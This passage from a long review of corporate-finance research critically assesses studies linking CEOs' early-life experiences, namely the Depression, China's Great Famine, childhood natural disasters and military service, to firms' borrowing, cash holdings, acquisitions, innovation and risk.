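Even a perfect control for age would not account for the other things this generation had in common. Its members began their careers during or soon after the Second World War and rose through companies in the long boom that followed. Many had served in the war, which the same study links with higher leverage.

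Firm fixed effects remove lasting differences between firms, such as the caution of old manufacturers that happen to employ older CEOs. They do not remove the age difference between CEOs, since a new CEO is usually younger than the one who is leaving. The successor also always serves later, so a general rise in borrowing would look like the effect of replacing a CEO who grew up in the Depression. Year controls can remove a rise that all firms share, but they do so by comparing CEOs in the same year, when those who grew up in the Depression still differ in age from the others.

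The main kink regressions control for industry but not for the individual firm or year. Kink is bounded between 0 and 8, and the statistical method that suits such a variable gives biased estimates when researchers add a separate constant for every firm. Malmendier and her co-authors therefore used a cruder measure, whether kink was above 1, to compare CEOs of the same firm. The Depression result was "less robust" in this test. They suggest that the matching of CEOs to firms may explain this, because a board can see a candidate's birth date more easily than his overconfidence. If so, some firms that preferred low debt may have picked CEOs from a generation known for thrift, and those CEOs need not have changed how much the firms borrowed.

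### A famine that varied by province

Studying China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 avoids part of this problem. The famine followed the forced collectivisation of farming and a drive for rapid industrial growth, and the government kept exporting grain while people starved. Estimates of the death toll range from at least 17 million to about 50 million. The famine reached the whole country but was far worse in some provinces than in others, and Guizhou, Anhui, Sichuan and Chongqing suffered most.

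A CEO born in Anhui in 1950 saw far more hunger as a child than one born the same year in a province where the famine was milder. The two are the same age in every year, so if the CEO from Anhui borrows less, neither age nor calendar year can be the reason. People from Anhui might still be thriftier in general, so a careful researcher would also compare CEOs from the two provinces who were born after 1961. If the gap appears only among those alive during the famine, the famine is a more likely cause than some lasting feature of the province.

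This comparison also has weaknesses. Local officials made the famine worse in some places by overstating harvests, and badly governed provinces may have differed in other ways that later affected business. The sample also includes only people who survived, and survivors from the worst-hit provinces may have been unusually tough or come from unusually well-connected families.

*CEOs' early-life experiences and corporate policy* (Zhang, 2017) used the differences between provinces in this way. CEOs from harder-hit provinces used less debt, held more cash and made fewer takeovers. The takeovers they did make performed better, and their firms' share prices were less volatile. This is a more direct test of the prediction about the Depression than anything in the American data, because it covers debt and cash and does not depend on comparing old CEOs with young ones.

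Li, Huang and Wang (2023), in *How Chief Executive Officers’ first-hand experience of the Great Chinese Famine…*, examined 2,163 listed Chinese companies from 2006 to 2017, with 14,555 yearly observations. Their first test used only birth years, counting CEOs born between 1942 and 1954, who were roughly 6 to 18 when the famine began, as having lived through it in their formative years. They measured risk by the volatility of the firm's share price in the following year, which averaged 49.6%. Volatility was 1 percentage point lower under these CEOs, or 2% of the average, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The estimated gap was 1.6 points in firms where the government held no shares.

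This test has the same flaw as the American one. Famine CEOs were much older than the rest, so Li and colleagues have to rely on a control for age to isolate the famine's effect. They argue that the famine mattered only to people who were between 6 and 18 at the time, because they found no significant effect for CEOs born earlier or later. The estimate was close to zero for those born between 1955 and 1961. But for those born in 1941 or before, it was a reduction of 1.8 points, nearly twice the main result, with a margin of error so wide that the true effect could be zero or several times larger. The data therefore cannot show that the famine had no effect on adults.

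Li and colleagues then examined the famine's severity, using 6,451 observations for which they knew where the CEO came from. They measured severity as a province's 1960 death rate minus its average in the years before the famine. Volatility rises with severity up to about 31 extra deaths per 1,000 people, then falls. At the highest severity in the data, 57 extra deaths per 1,000, the fitted curve is about 4 points below its peak and about 1 point above its value for the least affected province. Zhang found that caution increased steadily with severity, whereas on this curve CEOs from the worst-affected provinces take about as much risk as those from the least affected, and CEOs in between take more.

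Li and colleagues explain the curve with the idea that Bernile and his co-authors apply to natural disasters, that moderate hardship makes people bolder and severe hardship makes them cautious. But the evidence for the curve is fragile. Li and colleagues control for whether the CEO had been born when the famine began, which implies that some had not. For those CEOs, the severity of the famine measures something they did not live through. A separate control for the four worst provinces removes some of the variation in severity that the test needs. Li and colleagues also list no control for the year in the severity regressions, although Chinese share prices were far more volatile in some years than in others.

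### Fewer patents or more

Studies disagree more sharply about innovation. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CEO personal experiences and innovation conservatism*, studied Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2019 and found that firms led by famine CEOs spent less on research and development, applied for fewer patents, and got fewer patents for what they spent. These firms also borrowed more conservatively. Li and colleagues likewise found that firms spent less on research, relative to income, when their CEOs had been between 6 and 18 during the famine.

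Jia, Wang and Chen, in *Executive poverty experience and innovation performance*, found the opposite for the same stock market between 2012 and 2020. Companies innovated more if their executives had lived through famine early in life, which is how the paper defines "poverty experience". Some of the difference may arise because Jia and colleagues studied executives in general, whereas Dong and colleagues studied only CEOs. But if early scarcity has a simple and lasting effect on attitudes to risk, it is hard to see why it would push innovation in opposite directions in such similar samples.

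Researchers do not use the word "conservative" consistently. Dong and colleagues found that CEOs who had lived through famine tended to invest in buildings and equipment, which they interpret as caution because such investments are safer than research. Many American studies treat the same spending as a sign of risk-taking.

Dong and colleagues also rely on birth year. Because the famine was nationwide, they expect almost every Chinese CEO born before 1959 to have experienced it. That group includes everyone who turned 18 during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966 to 1976, when the chance of going to university fell sharply. *Fact of the Week* (2020), published by ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, reports that Zhangkai Huang and colleagues used this disruption to estimate the effect of education. They found that Chinese firms led by a CEO without a college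 degree filed 28% fewer patent applications. Lost education, rather than hunger, may therefore explain some of the shortfall in patents under CEOs who lived through the famine.

The Cultural Revolution may also have made the same people cautious, independently of the famine. Shen and Zhao (2024), in *Early-life Experience of Social Violence and CEOs’ Risk-taking Attitudes*, found that CEOs who grew up amid more of its violence made fewer acquisitions, especially riskier ones. A CEO born in Anhui in 1950 lived through famine at nine and political violence at sixteen, and had little hope of a university place at eighteen. Comparing provinces can separate the famine's effects from those of later events only if the provinces with the worst hunger were not also the ones with the worst violence or the greatest loss of schooling.

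## Childhood disasters and the severity of the harm

A tornado can flatten one American county and miss the next, so two CEOs born in the same state in the same year may have had very different exposure to disasters as children. The Depression study, by contrast, counted everyone born in the 1920s as exposed. Bernile and colleagues used these local differences to test the effects of both exposure and its severity. They found that CEOs with some exposure to deadly disasters ran riskier firms than CEOs with none, while CEOs with the heaviest exposure ran safer ones. The relationship between exposure and risk is shaped like an upside-down U.

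### Counting deaths in the birth county

Bernile and his co-authors began with 6,804 CEOs who ran companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed firms, between 1992 and 2012. They found a reliable date and place of birth for 2,102 of them. They then dropped CEOs born abroad, CEOs whose birth county they could not determine, and firms with missing accounts. That left 1,508 CEOs and 8,533 yearly observations of their firms.

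They also compiled almost 658,000 county-level records of natural disasters from 1900 to 2010, including earthquakes, hurricanes, floods, landslides and fires. For each year they divided the disaster deaths in a county by its population, then averaged this rate over the years when the CEO was 5 to 15. A third of the CEOs came from counties with no disaster deaths in those years. The roughly 10% of CEOs with the highest average rates form the "extreme" group, and the remaining 56% form the "medium" group.

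As an illustration, Bernile and his co-authors present two heads of Apple as very different cases. Tim Cook's birthplace, Mobile in Alabama, had 57 natural disasters but only about one death in the relevant years of his childhood. Steve Jobs's birthplace, San Francisco, had 39 disasters and about 32 deaths. Both men belong in the medium group, because a single death is enough to enter it and the extreme group starts at a death rate of roughly 0.05%. San Francisco had about 740,000 people in 1960, so it would have needed some 370 deaths to reach that cutoff. A child can therefore count as having medium exposure because one person in the county died, even if the child never knew about it.

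The main regressions compare different CEOs of the same firm and control for the calendar year, the CEO's birth year and birth state, and the county's average rate of disaster deaths from 1900 to 2010. Someone from a tornado-prone part of Kansas may differ from someone from a safer place for many reasons. Controlling for the county's average death rate brings the comparison closer to one between Kansans who happened to grow up in a deadly decade and Kansans who grew up in a quiet one.

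### Bolder after a few deaths, more cautious after many

The table gives the main results as gaps, in percentage points, relative to CEOs with no exposure. The raw gaps are differences between simple averages, and the adjusted gaps are the estimates with all the controls.

| | Average, unexposed CEOs | Medium, raw gap | Medium, adjusted gap | Extreme, raw gap | Extreme, adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
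| Leverage | 26% | 0 | +3.3 | −2 | −3.5 |
| Cash as a share of assets | 11% | 0 | −1.2 | +2 | +2.2 |
| Chance of announcing an acquisition in a year | 42% | +1 | +6.1 | −9 | −8.1 |
| Share-price volatility | 38.4% | +0.6 | +3.7 | −1.6 | −3.6 |

These are large effects. Average leverage in the whole sample is 25.4%, and the adjusted gap between the medium and extreme groups is 6.8 percentage points. Bernile and his co-authors calculate that a firm's market-to-book ratio, one of the best-known predictors of leverage, would have to change by four standard deviations to move leverage by a similar amount.

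The extreme group's caution is visible in the simple averages, but the medium group's boldness appears clearly only after the controls are added. Bernile and his co-authors reasonably argue that the simple averages are a poor guide because they mix CEOs of different generations. They also tried more flexible versions of the controls, and the medium group's extra leverage stayed at about 3 points. Even so, the rising half of the upside-down U depends more on the statistical model than the falling half does.

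CEOs' choices about how to fill a financing deficit follow the same pattern. Suppose a firm has a $100 million deficit and an unexposed CEO borrows $69 million of it, in line with the sample average. Bernile and colleagues estimate that a CEO with medium exposure would borrow almost $5 million more, or about $74 million, and that one with extreme exposure would borrow $15 million to $16 million less, or about $53 million. The medium-exposure estimate is less certain, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

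The other estimates don't make clear where a CEO with extreme exposure gets the missing $16 million. Retained earnings supply about $4.5 million more than under an unexposed CEO. The estimate for new shares is about $7 million lower, although that difference could easily be due to chance. The three estimates need not add up, because Bernile and his co-authors ran a separate regression for each source of money.

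Medium-exposure CEOs also made riskier acquisitions. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely than unexposed CEOs to pay entirely in shares and 7.9 points more likely to buy a firm in another industry. Investors seem to have disliked these deals, because the buyer's share price did 0.57% worse than under unexposed CEOs over the five days around the announcement. It did 1.25% better when the buyer had an extreme-exposure CEO. But extreme-exposure CEOs paid entirely in shares and bought outside their industry about as often as unexposed CEOs did, so neither measure shows them taking less risk.

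Compared with firms led by unexposed CEOs, firms with medium-exposure CEOs also had credit ratings about half a step lower on a 27-step scale, and firms with extreme-exposure CEOs had ratings a little more than half a step higher. The gap between the medium and extreme groups is about one step, such as from BBB to BBB−. Banks charged the medium group about 0.2 percentage points more interest than the unexposed group, and the extreme group 0.1 to 0.3 points less. The 0.1-point estimate, which comes from the model with the most controls, is not statistically significant.

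The bankruptcy results are much weaker evidence. Bernile and his co-authors estimate that a firm's chance of filing for bankruptcy in the following year was 0.9 percentage points higher under medium-exposure CEOs and 1.5 points lower under extreme-exposure CEOs. Since the average chance was only about 1%, the second estimate implies a probability below zero. The summary figures for the extreme group point to only one bankruptcy in 833 firm-years, too few to support a separate estimate.

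### Birthplace as a stand-in for childhood

Neither Apple CEO spent most of his childhood in the county where he was born. Cook grew up mainly in Robertsdale, in the county next to Mobile, and Jobs in Mountain View and Los Altos, south of San Francisco. Bernile and his co-authors knew that such moves could be a problem, so they checked which states had issued the CEOs' Social Security numbers, typically when the CEOs were about 15. For about three-quarters of the CEOs, it was the state where they were born.

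They then repeated the analysis on these CEOs alone. Some differences grew and others shrank, although they report that the results became stronger "across the board". The medium group's extra leverage rose from 3.3 to 4.1 points, and the extreme group's shortfall in acquisitions grew from 8.1 to 15.1 points. But the medium group's extra acquisitions fell from 6.1 to 3.1 points, its extra volatility fell from 3.7 to 2.5 points, and the extreme group's leverage gap shrank from 3.5 to 2.9 points. The upside-down U remains, but this check would not detect a move within the same state, like Cook's or Jobs's.

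Adra, Gao and colleagues, in *Early-Life Disaster Exposure and the Investment Response to Monetary Policy* (2025), looked for the county where each CEO grew up instead of the county of birth. In the years up to 2012, 52% of their CEOs counted as exposed to a disaster. Using birth counties raised the share to 64.5%, close to the 66.8% in the original study. At least one CEO in eight therefore changes category when researchers use this better record of childhood.

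These mistakes tend to overstate exposure, because birth counties show more of it than the counties where CEOs grew up. Hospitals may be part of the reason, since many people are born in a city hospital and grow up in a smaller place nearby, and a county with more people is more likely to record at least one death. Bernile and his co-authors believe the mistakes are random, which would make them less of a problem because random errors usually make a real effect look smaller.

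County size could also distort the results. Almost any county with a million people will have at least one disaster death in ten years, so most CEOs born in big cities will fall into the medium group. A county that size would need 500 deaths to reach a rate of 0.05%, but a county of 10,000 would need only five. Many of the CEOs in the unexposed and extreme groups will therefore come from small counties. Some of the difference between medium-exposure CEOs and the rest could then reflect differences between people from cities and people from small towns.

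Bernile and his co-authors do not list county population among their controls, and their other checks do not rule out the possibility that growing up in a city explains some of their results. In one, they measured how far a county's death rate in the CEO's childhood departed from its own long-run average. Rates in large counties stay close to the average, so CEOs from those counties would still tend to land in the middle group. City upbringing could not easily explain why the extreme group is more cautious than the unexposed group, since both would contain many people from small counties. It is a more serious problem for the claim that moderate exposure makes CEOs bolder.

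Bernile and his co-authors ran the placebo test 500 times, giving each CEO a random birth county. The estimates were significant, in the same direction as the real ones and at least as large in only 0.6% to 1.4% of the runs for the medium group and 0.4% to 1.6% for the extreme group. The method is therefore very unlikely to have produced the real results by chance. But giving a CEO from Chicago a random county removes the effects of growing up in a big city along with the effects of Chicago's disasters, so the test cannot separate the two.

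### Missing disasters and missing CEOs

An existing database covers disasters from 1960 onwards, but Bernile and his co-authors had to compile the earlier records from government lists, Wikipedia and old news reports. They left out events for which they could not find the details, and the early records cover mostly large disasters. The 1,476 hurricane records from before 1960 average 15 deaths each, while the 8,189 later ones average about one death for every eight records. Some CEOs whom the study classes as unexposed may therefore have lived through small deadly disasters that are missing from the data.

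CEOs born before 1945, whose relevant childhood years all fell before 1960, account for more than half of the observations. Among these older CEOs, medium exposure made almost no difference to leverage (−0.2 points), while extreme exposure lowered it by 7.7 points. Both exposed groups held less cash than the unexposed group, although the extreme group's difference could be due to chance. Medium exposure was also associated with more acquisitions and higher volatility. The paper's best-known result, an upside-down U in leverage, therefore comes from including younger CEOs, since the older CEOs' leverage shows only caution after extreme exposure.

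The effect of the missing CEOs is harder to assess. Bernile and his co-authors had birthplaces for 31% of the CEOs they started with, and could use only 22%. These CEOs ran firms about seven times as large as the typical American listed firm, probably because biographers write about the heads of big companies. The researchers accept that their results may not apply to other CEOs, but see no reason why the missing data should distort comparisons within the sample. It could do so if bold CEOs whose firms fail early are less likely to have published biographies than those whose bets pay off, because the sample would then contain too few of the failures.

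### Parents, neighbours and successors

Parents choose where their children grow up, and those who settle on a flood plain may be more comfortable with risk than other people. Their children could inherit that attitude without ever seeing a flood. Controlling for a county's long-run death rate deals with part of this problem, and comparing affected counties with unaffected ones within 100 miles deals with more of it. For this comparison, Bernile and his co-authors counted a county as affected if a disaster killed at least five people and more than 0.05% of the population.

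Firms led by CEOs from the affected counties had 5.4 points lower leverage, 2.7 points more cash and 6.2 points lower volatility. They were also 10.7 points less likely to announce an acquisition in a given year. These gaps are bigger than those between the extreme and unexposed groups in the main results, and the upside-down U may explain why. The neighbours had escaped a major disaster, but many of them had probably had medium exposure. If 63% of them had, as among the non-extreme CEOs in the full sample, the main results would imply a leverage gap of 3.5 + 0.63 × 3.3, or 5.6 points, close to the observed 5.4.

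The comparison is good evidence that CEOs from badly hit counties run more cautious firms, and that the region they came from is not the reason. It does not separately test whether moderate exposure makes CEOs bolder. It also reuses about three-quarters of the observations from the main analysis, so the close agreement between the two results is weaker confirmation than it would be in new data.

Even a perfect comparison between neighbouring counties would not show which part of a disaster changed the child. A major flood kills people, but it also destroys homes, shuts schools and ruins family businesses. Bernile and his co-authors also sorted CEOs by economic damage instead of deaths and got similar results, with leverage 3.9 points higher after medium damage and 2.7 points lower after extreme damage. The two measures have a correlation of 0.83, too high for the researchers to separate their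 effects. A CEO from a devastated county may avoid debt because of the danger he saw as a child, or because he watched his parents struggle to repay a loan for repairs.

Firm fixed effects also limit the evidence, because the estimates depend on successions in which the new CEO belongs to a different exposure group from the old one. The sample contains 678 successions. In 85 of them, outside events determined the timing and the accounts were complete, and the exposure group changed in 41 of those 85. If the same proportion holds for the rest, about 330 successions support the main results, and far fewer of them involve the extreme group, which has only about 166 CEOs.

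Bernile and his co-authors examined the 41 successions separately, comparing 20 firms whose new CEO should have been more willing to take risks with 21 whose new CEO should have been less willing. Leverage rose by about 2 points more in the first group, and volatility by 4.5 points more. A leverage gap of that size would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and the difference in cash was not significant. The 20 firms also combine three kinds of change in exposure: from none to medium, from extreme to medium, and from extreme to none. If only severe disasters mattered, the two changes from extreme exposure would still increase risk-taking.

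The leverage result does not depend on CEO successions, however. In a comparison of CEOs within industries, with each CEO's time at a firm reduced to a single observation, leverage was 3.0 points higher in the medium group and 3.4 points lower in the extreme group. This version uses every CEO, but it does not compare each firm with itself, so lasting differences between firms could affect the result.

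### Later tests of the upside-down U

Adra and colleagues looked for the same pattern in how firms respond to surprise changes in American monetary policy. They followed 447 firms from 1994 to 2019 and measured each firm's investment over the two years after a surprise, relative to its existing plant and equipment. The figures below are for a surprise of typical size (one standard deviation).

| Change in investment over two years | No exposure | Moderate exposure | Extreme exposure |
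|---|---|---|---|
| After a surprise loosening | +2.1% | +4.4% | +1.4% |
| After a surprise tightening | −2.6% | −0.6% | −3.1% |

Moderately exposed CEOs invested more when money became cheaper and cut investment less when it became more expensive. The upside-down U appears again, but it is weaker. CEOs with extreme exposure behaved much like CEOs with none, whereas in the original study they were clearly more cautious. Adra and his co-authors had predicted this weaker pattern. They also define extreme exposure differently, as the top tenth of exposed CEOs rather than of all CEOs, so the group makes up only about 4% of their observations.

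Their results fit the idea that a CEO's history matters more when the CEO has more power. At firms with less independent boards, moderately exposed CEOs responded to a loosening with extra investment equal to 4.5% of existing capital, compared with 0.7% at firms with more independent boards, which could be chance. Boards were also more likely to force out moderately exposed CEOs after policy surprises, perhaps because they thought these CEOs took too much risk. Unlike Bernile and his co-authors, Adra and his co-authors do not list controls for the CEO's birth year or birth state, so generational differences may explain part of the result.

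*How Early Trauma Shapes CEO Risk Appetite* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a different picture, based on how 574 American firms borrowed from 2002 to 2017. Bonds made up 54% of the average firm's debt and bank loans 35%. Under CEOs who had experienced a disaster in childhood, the share of bonds was 7.4 percentage points higher and the share of bank loans 6.8 points lower. Banks watch their borrowers closely and can impose conditions, while bondholders are scattered and find it harder to act together. The researchers conclude that these CEOs want freedom to take risks.

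They found the largest shift among CEOs who had lived through the most severe disasters, with bonds 9.8 points higher, and no significant shift among those with mild exposure. If a preference for bonds is a sign of boldness, severe exposure made CEOs bolder, the opposite of what Bernile and his co-authors found. But the comparison is odd because, according to the notes to the results, the baseline is a narrow band of moderately exposed CEOs rather than CEOs with no exposure. The severe group is also tiny, at 5% of the study's 687 CEOs, or about 34 people.

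Severely exposed CEOs might instead issue more bonds because their firms are cautious and can therefore sell bonds at lower interest rates. Bernile and colleagues found that firms with extreme-exposure CEOs had better credit ratings and paid less interest on their bonds, and they suggested that riskier firms may have to rely on banks because bond investors turn them away. Li and colleagues control for whether a firm has a rating and whether that rating is investment grade, but firms in the same category can still differ considerably in credit quality.

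The result also disappeared when they compared different CEOs of the same firm. The estimate for bonds fell to 0.8 points, and the estimate for bank loans changed sign, to 4.1 points higher. Neither was statistically significant. Li and his co-authors note that their firms changed CEO too rarely for this test to work well, and that only 80 of the CEOs had been exposed. This may explain the imprecise estimates, but it also means that their main finding comes from comparing different firms, which may have hired different kinds of CEO.

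They tried to deal with this by studying 23 successions in which the CEO's disaster experience changed, 14 from a CEO without such experience to one with it and 9 the reverse. As the main text describes it, the test labels both kinds of succession the same way, even though they should move a firm's debt in opposite directions. The large effect they report, a 14-point rise in the share of bonds, is therefore hard to interpret.

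### Boldness or caution from any exposure

Hedging means buying contracts that protect a firm against changes in interest rates, exchange rates or commodity prices. For *CEOs’ Early-Life Disaster Experiences and Corporate Hedging Activities* (2026), Li, Sun and Zeng searched the annual reports of 1,191 American firms for signs of these contracts. Firms whose CEOs had lived through a disaster between the ages of 5 and 15 were 1.39 to 1.72 times more likely to hedge. They interpret this as costly caution, because hedging by these CEOs was associated with lower firm value.

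The hedging study's main measure records only whether a CEO was exposed, so it cannot show an upside-down U, though its results can still conflict with one. Bernile and his co-authors had five medium-exposure CEOs in their sample for every extreme-exposure CEO. So if moderate exposure makes people bolder, exposed CEOs as a whole should hedge less, unless the hedging study counts mainly severe disasters. However, hedging is not always a sign of caution. A CEO who borrows heavily at variable interest rates has more reason to insure against a rise in rates, so a bold borrower could also hedge often.

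Li, Sun and Zeng also found that CEOs exposed to disasters before the age of 5 were about 1.5 times more likely to hedge. Researchers usually start the exposure period at 5 because lasting memories begin to form at about that age. The similar effect of earlier disasters suggests that CEOs may not need to remember a disaster to be affected by it. Stress could affect a young child's development without leaving a memory, and research on pollution before birth takes this possibility further. Alternatively, the result could reflect something else about the families and counties involved, which would also undermine the findings for older children.

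Other studies have linked disaster exposure to outcomes that are harder to classify as cautious or bold. According to Li and colleagues' review of earlier work, Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that firms led by exposed CEOs had a higher crash risk, the chance of a sudden, large fall in the share price. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that exposed CEOs led firms to take more responsibility for the people they affect. A higher crash risk suggests boldness, or perhaps a habit of holding back bad news until it all comes out at once. More responsible conduct could come from concern for others or, just as easily, from caution about lawsuits. As Li and colleagues describe them, both findings concern exposure in general, so neither supports an upside-down U.

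The upside-down U can make such conflicts too easy to explain away, because researchers can call the disasters moderate if they find boldness and severe if they find caution. In the bond study, Li and colleagues cite Bernile and his co-authors as evidence that disaster experience leads CEOs to borrow more and make more acquisitions. The hedging study by Li, Sun and Zeng cites the same paper as evidence of the opposite effect. Yiwei Li co-wrote both studies, and each gives half of the original result. For a fair test, researchers would have to state in advance how many deaths count as severe.

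### The same CEOs and the same disasters

These studies provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated studies would. All of them take American CEOs from the same commercial database, ExecuComp, and match them to disasters in a childhood or birth county, usually at ages 5 to 15. The studies of bonds and of hedging start with the same 8,808 CEOs. Adra and colleagues used many of the same sources for their disaster records as Bernile and his co-authors, including Wikipedia's lists of fires. If the early records miss small disasters, or if exposure partly measures the size of a county, all the studies could have the same error.

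The outcomes overlap too. A firm that borrows heavily will usually have a lower credit rating, pay more interest and have a more volatile share price. If a few heavily indebted firms fell into the medium group by chance, all of these measures would show the same upside-down U.

Studies using the shared data have reached different results, partly because researchers disagree about who counts as exposed. The share of exposed CEOs is 66.8% in the original study, 42% in Adra and colleagues' full sample and 11.6% in the bond study, which counts only "significant" disasters. Most of the CEOs whom the bond study treats as unexposed would probably have been in the medium group in the original study, so the two papers compare exposed CEOs with different kinds of people.

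Studies of other kinds of hardship offer more independent evidence, and they support the link between severe harm and caution better than the link between mild harm and boldness. Zhang found that CEOs' caution rose steadily with the severity of the Chinese famine, with no sign of a bolder group in the middle. Adra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ru and colleagues of CEOs who had lived through severe disease outbreaks early in life. When COVID-19 arrived, these CEOs' firms slowed the growth of their capital spending more than other firms did, especially in the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. Those CEOs faced a danger like the one they had known as children, unlike a CEO who lived through a flood and now has to decide how much to borrow.

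## Military service: bolder borrowing, lower investment

Unlike a childhood disaster, military service is sometimes a choice, though the draft has forced many people to serve. Benmelech and Frydman (2014), in *Military CEOs*, report that 59% of the CEOs of large listed American companies in 1980 had served in the military, compared with 6.2% in 2006.

The two best-known studies of CEOs who served in the military disagree about leverage. Malmendier and colleagues found that firms had higher leverage under veterans, especially veterans of the Second World War, than under other CEOs of the same firm. Benmelech and Frydman found that veterans' firms invested less, faced fewer accusations of fraud and held their value better when their industry was in trouble. Those findings are compatible with higher leverage, but Benmelech and Frydman also found slightly lower leverage under veterans. The most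 likely explanation is that only the Second World War generation borrowed more, since the typical veteran in Benmelech and Frydman's sample was too young to have fought in that war.

### Second World War veterans and debt

Malmendier and her co-authors expected veterans to borrow aggressively because psychologists had linked combat to later risk-taking. They also thought victory in the Second World War might have taught people to associate aggression with success. For the large firms in their Depression test, they found directory entries for 285 CEOs, 64 of whom had served in the military.

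Market leverage was 3.5 percentage points higher under veterans than under other CEOs of the same firm, or about 13% of average leverage. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The whole effect came from Second World War veterans, whose firms had leverage 7 points higher than other veterans' firms, or a quarter of the average. The other veterans borrowed almost exactly as much as CEOs who had never served.

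Two other findings suggest that veterans were bold. They made more acquisitions, and newspapers were less likely to describe them as "cautious" or "frugal", even after the researchers controlled for age and total press coverage.

The evidence on debt is less consistent. Heavy borrowing should reduce kink, the measure of unused tax savings, but Malmendier and her co-authors found no significant relation between kink and military service. The results are also weaker for book leverage than for market leverage, which rises whenever the share price falls. Veterans' firms were somewhat less profitable, so falling share prices could account for part of the gap. When the researchers added controls for the previous five years of share returns, and for the CEO's overconfidence and shareholdings, the estimate for Second World War veterans fell from 7 to 5.2 points. A gap that large would arise by chance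 about 9% of the time.

### Lower investment and fewer accusations of fraud

Benmelech and Frydman used a much larger sample of 4,013 CEOs, who ran 2,402 firms between 1980 and 2006. About 1,100 had served in the military, for slightly under four years on average. The first two columns of the table give simple averages. The last two give the percentage-point difference between firms run by veterans and other firms. The first of these controls for industry, year, firm size, and the CEO's age and background, and the second uses the Korean War draft as an instrument for military service.

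| | Non-veterans | Veterans | Gap with controls | Gap using the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital investment, % of assets | 7.9 | 8.3 | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Research and development, % of assets | 5.3 | 3.3 | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| Book leverage, % | 25.8 | 27.3 | −1.4 | +5.1 |
| Market leverage, % | 25.3 | 29.9 | −1.6 | +3.0 |
| Alleged fraud beginning that year, % | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

On simple averages, veterans' firms invested more and borrowed more. Both differences reverse once Benmelech and Frydman add their controls, so the finding that veterans are cautious depends on those controls being right. The controls are needed because veterans were older, ran larger firms, and mostly served as CEOs in the earlier years of the sample. Benmelech and Frydman describe the relation with investment and financial policy as "not exceedingly strong", since only four of the eight outcomes they tested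 differed significantly. Acquisitions did not. The gap in market leverage was also no longer significant when they excluded CEOs who had served in the military for more than six years.

The fraud result is statistically stronger. Benmelech and Frydman matched their CEOs to 132 cases of alleged fraud between 1994 and 2004 that led to shareholder lawsuits. With controls, a veteran's firm was 0.7 percentage points less likely to begin an alleged fraud in a given year, a reduction equal to 70% of the average rate. An MBA made no significant difference. But the veterans' rate of 0.3% comes from 1,814 yearly observations, or only about five cases, so a few more lawsuits against veterans' firms would have made the gap much smaller.

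To test performance in downturns, Benmelech and Frydman counted an industry as distressed in any year when its profitability was in the bottom quarter of the range for 1975 to 2006. Distress reduced a firm's ratio of market value to book value by about 0.09 under a non-veteran, and veterans avoided roughly 70% of that fall. The result looked less favourable to veterans when the study used the draft as an instrument. The ratio was then lower under veterans in both kinds of year, by 0.57 in ordinary years and 0.24 in distressed ones.

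### What the draft removes and what it leaves

If cautious men were more likely to enlist, or the army preferred them, veterans would run cautious firms even if service had no effect on them. Benmelech and Frydman therefore used birth year as an instrument for military service, because men born in some years were much more likely to serve than men born in others.

The Vietnam draft lottery would have been the best instrument because it selected men by chance, but only two of the 193 CEOs born between 1950 and 1953 had served. Benmelech and Frydman therefore compared CEOs born between 1931 and 1936, who were more exposed to the Korean War draft, with CEOs born between 1937 and 1942, who turned 18 after the war. The older group was 18 percentage points more likely to have served, and the estimates imply that its firms invested about 0.7 percentage points less. Dividing the difference in investment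 by the difference in service rates gives a reduction of about 3.8 points for each CEO whom the draft brought into the military.

This comparison removes the influence of each CEO's choice to serve or not and reduces the error caused by gaps in the service records. But it attributes every difference between the two groups to military service and multiplies that difference by more than five. If the older CEOs invested 0.3 points less for some unrelated reason, the estimated effect of service would be wrong by about 1.7 points.

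One such reason is that the older men were small children during the Depression, while most of the younger men were born as it was ending or later. Another is that the older men are closer to retirement in any given year, when a CEO may be less willing to start a ten-year project. The only age control in the instrumented regressions is whether the CEO is younger than 57.

The estimates are large enough to suggest that they reflect something besides military service. The Korean War comparison implies that service cuts research spending by 4.6% of assets, when the average firm spends only about 4.8%. When Benmelech and Frydman instead used a simple trend in birth year across the whole sample, the estimated cut was 11.7% of assets, more than twice what the average firm spends. They call their instrumented results "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems fair for the direction of the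 effect, though the evidence for its size seems weaker than that.

### Which firms hire veterans

The draft influenced who served in the army, but not which companies later hired them. Benmelech and Frydman could not use firm fixed effects to rule out the possibility that conservative firms prefer veterans, because too few of their firms switched between a veteran and a non-veteran CEO. They warn that their results may reflect veterans going to firms that were already more conservative than others in the same industry.

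Benmelech and Frydman checked how much firms had invested before they appointed a new CEO. Among almost 700 appointments, firms that had invested less than their industry were no more likely to choose a veteran. If anything, veterans went to firms that had spent heavily, especially on research over the previous five years, although that estimate is only marginally significant. This is some evidence against the idea that veterans inherited low spending. But a board that thought its firm had spent too much on research could have hired a veteran to cut it. Benmelech and Frydman did not run the same check for leverage or fraud.

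The lack of firm fixed effects could also explain why the two studies' results on debt differ. Suppose cautious firms with leverage of 20% tend to hire veterans as CEOs, who then raise it to 23%, while bolder firms hire other CEOs and stay at 30%. Comparing CEOs within a firm would show that veterans raise leverage by 3 percentage points, but comparing across firms would show that firms led by veterans have 7 points less. In the data of Malmendier and colleagues, military service had almost no correlation with leverage across firms but a positive relation within them, which loosely fits this explanation. However, neither study shows that firms with little debt prefer to hire veterans.

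The within-firm result also comes from a small sample. Benmelech and Frydman thought 2,402 firms had too few switches between veterans and non-veterans to support an estimate. Malmendier and her co-authors based theirs on switches among 210 firms, over a shorter period when veterans were more common. A few unusual successions could have strongly influenced the result.

### Different wars, combat and conscription

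The explanation with the most support is that the two studies cover veterans of different wars. In Benmelech and Frydman's data, the veterans were born in 1931 on average, counting each CEO once for every year in charge. Someone born that year was 14 when the Second World War ended. If only veterans of that war borrowed more, a sample of mostly younger men would show little or no increase in leverage. Benmelech and Frydman's small negative gap is close to that, and the instrumented estimates are too imprecise to rule it out, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way on the Korean War estimate for market leverage.

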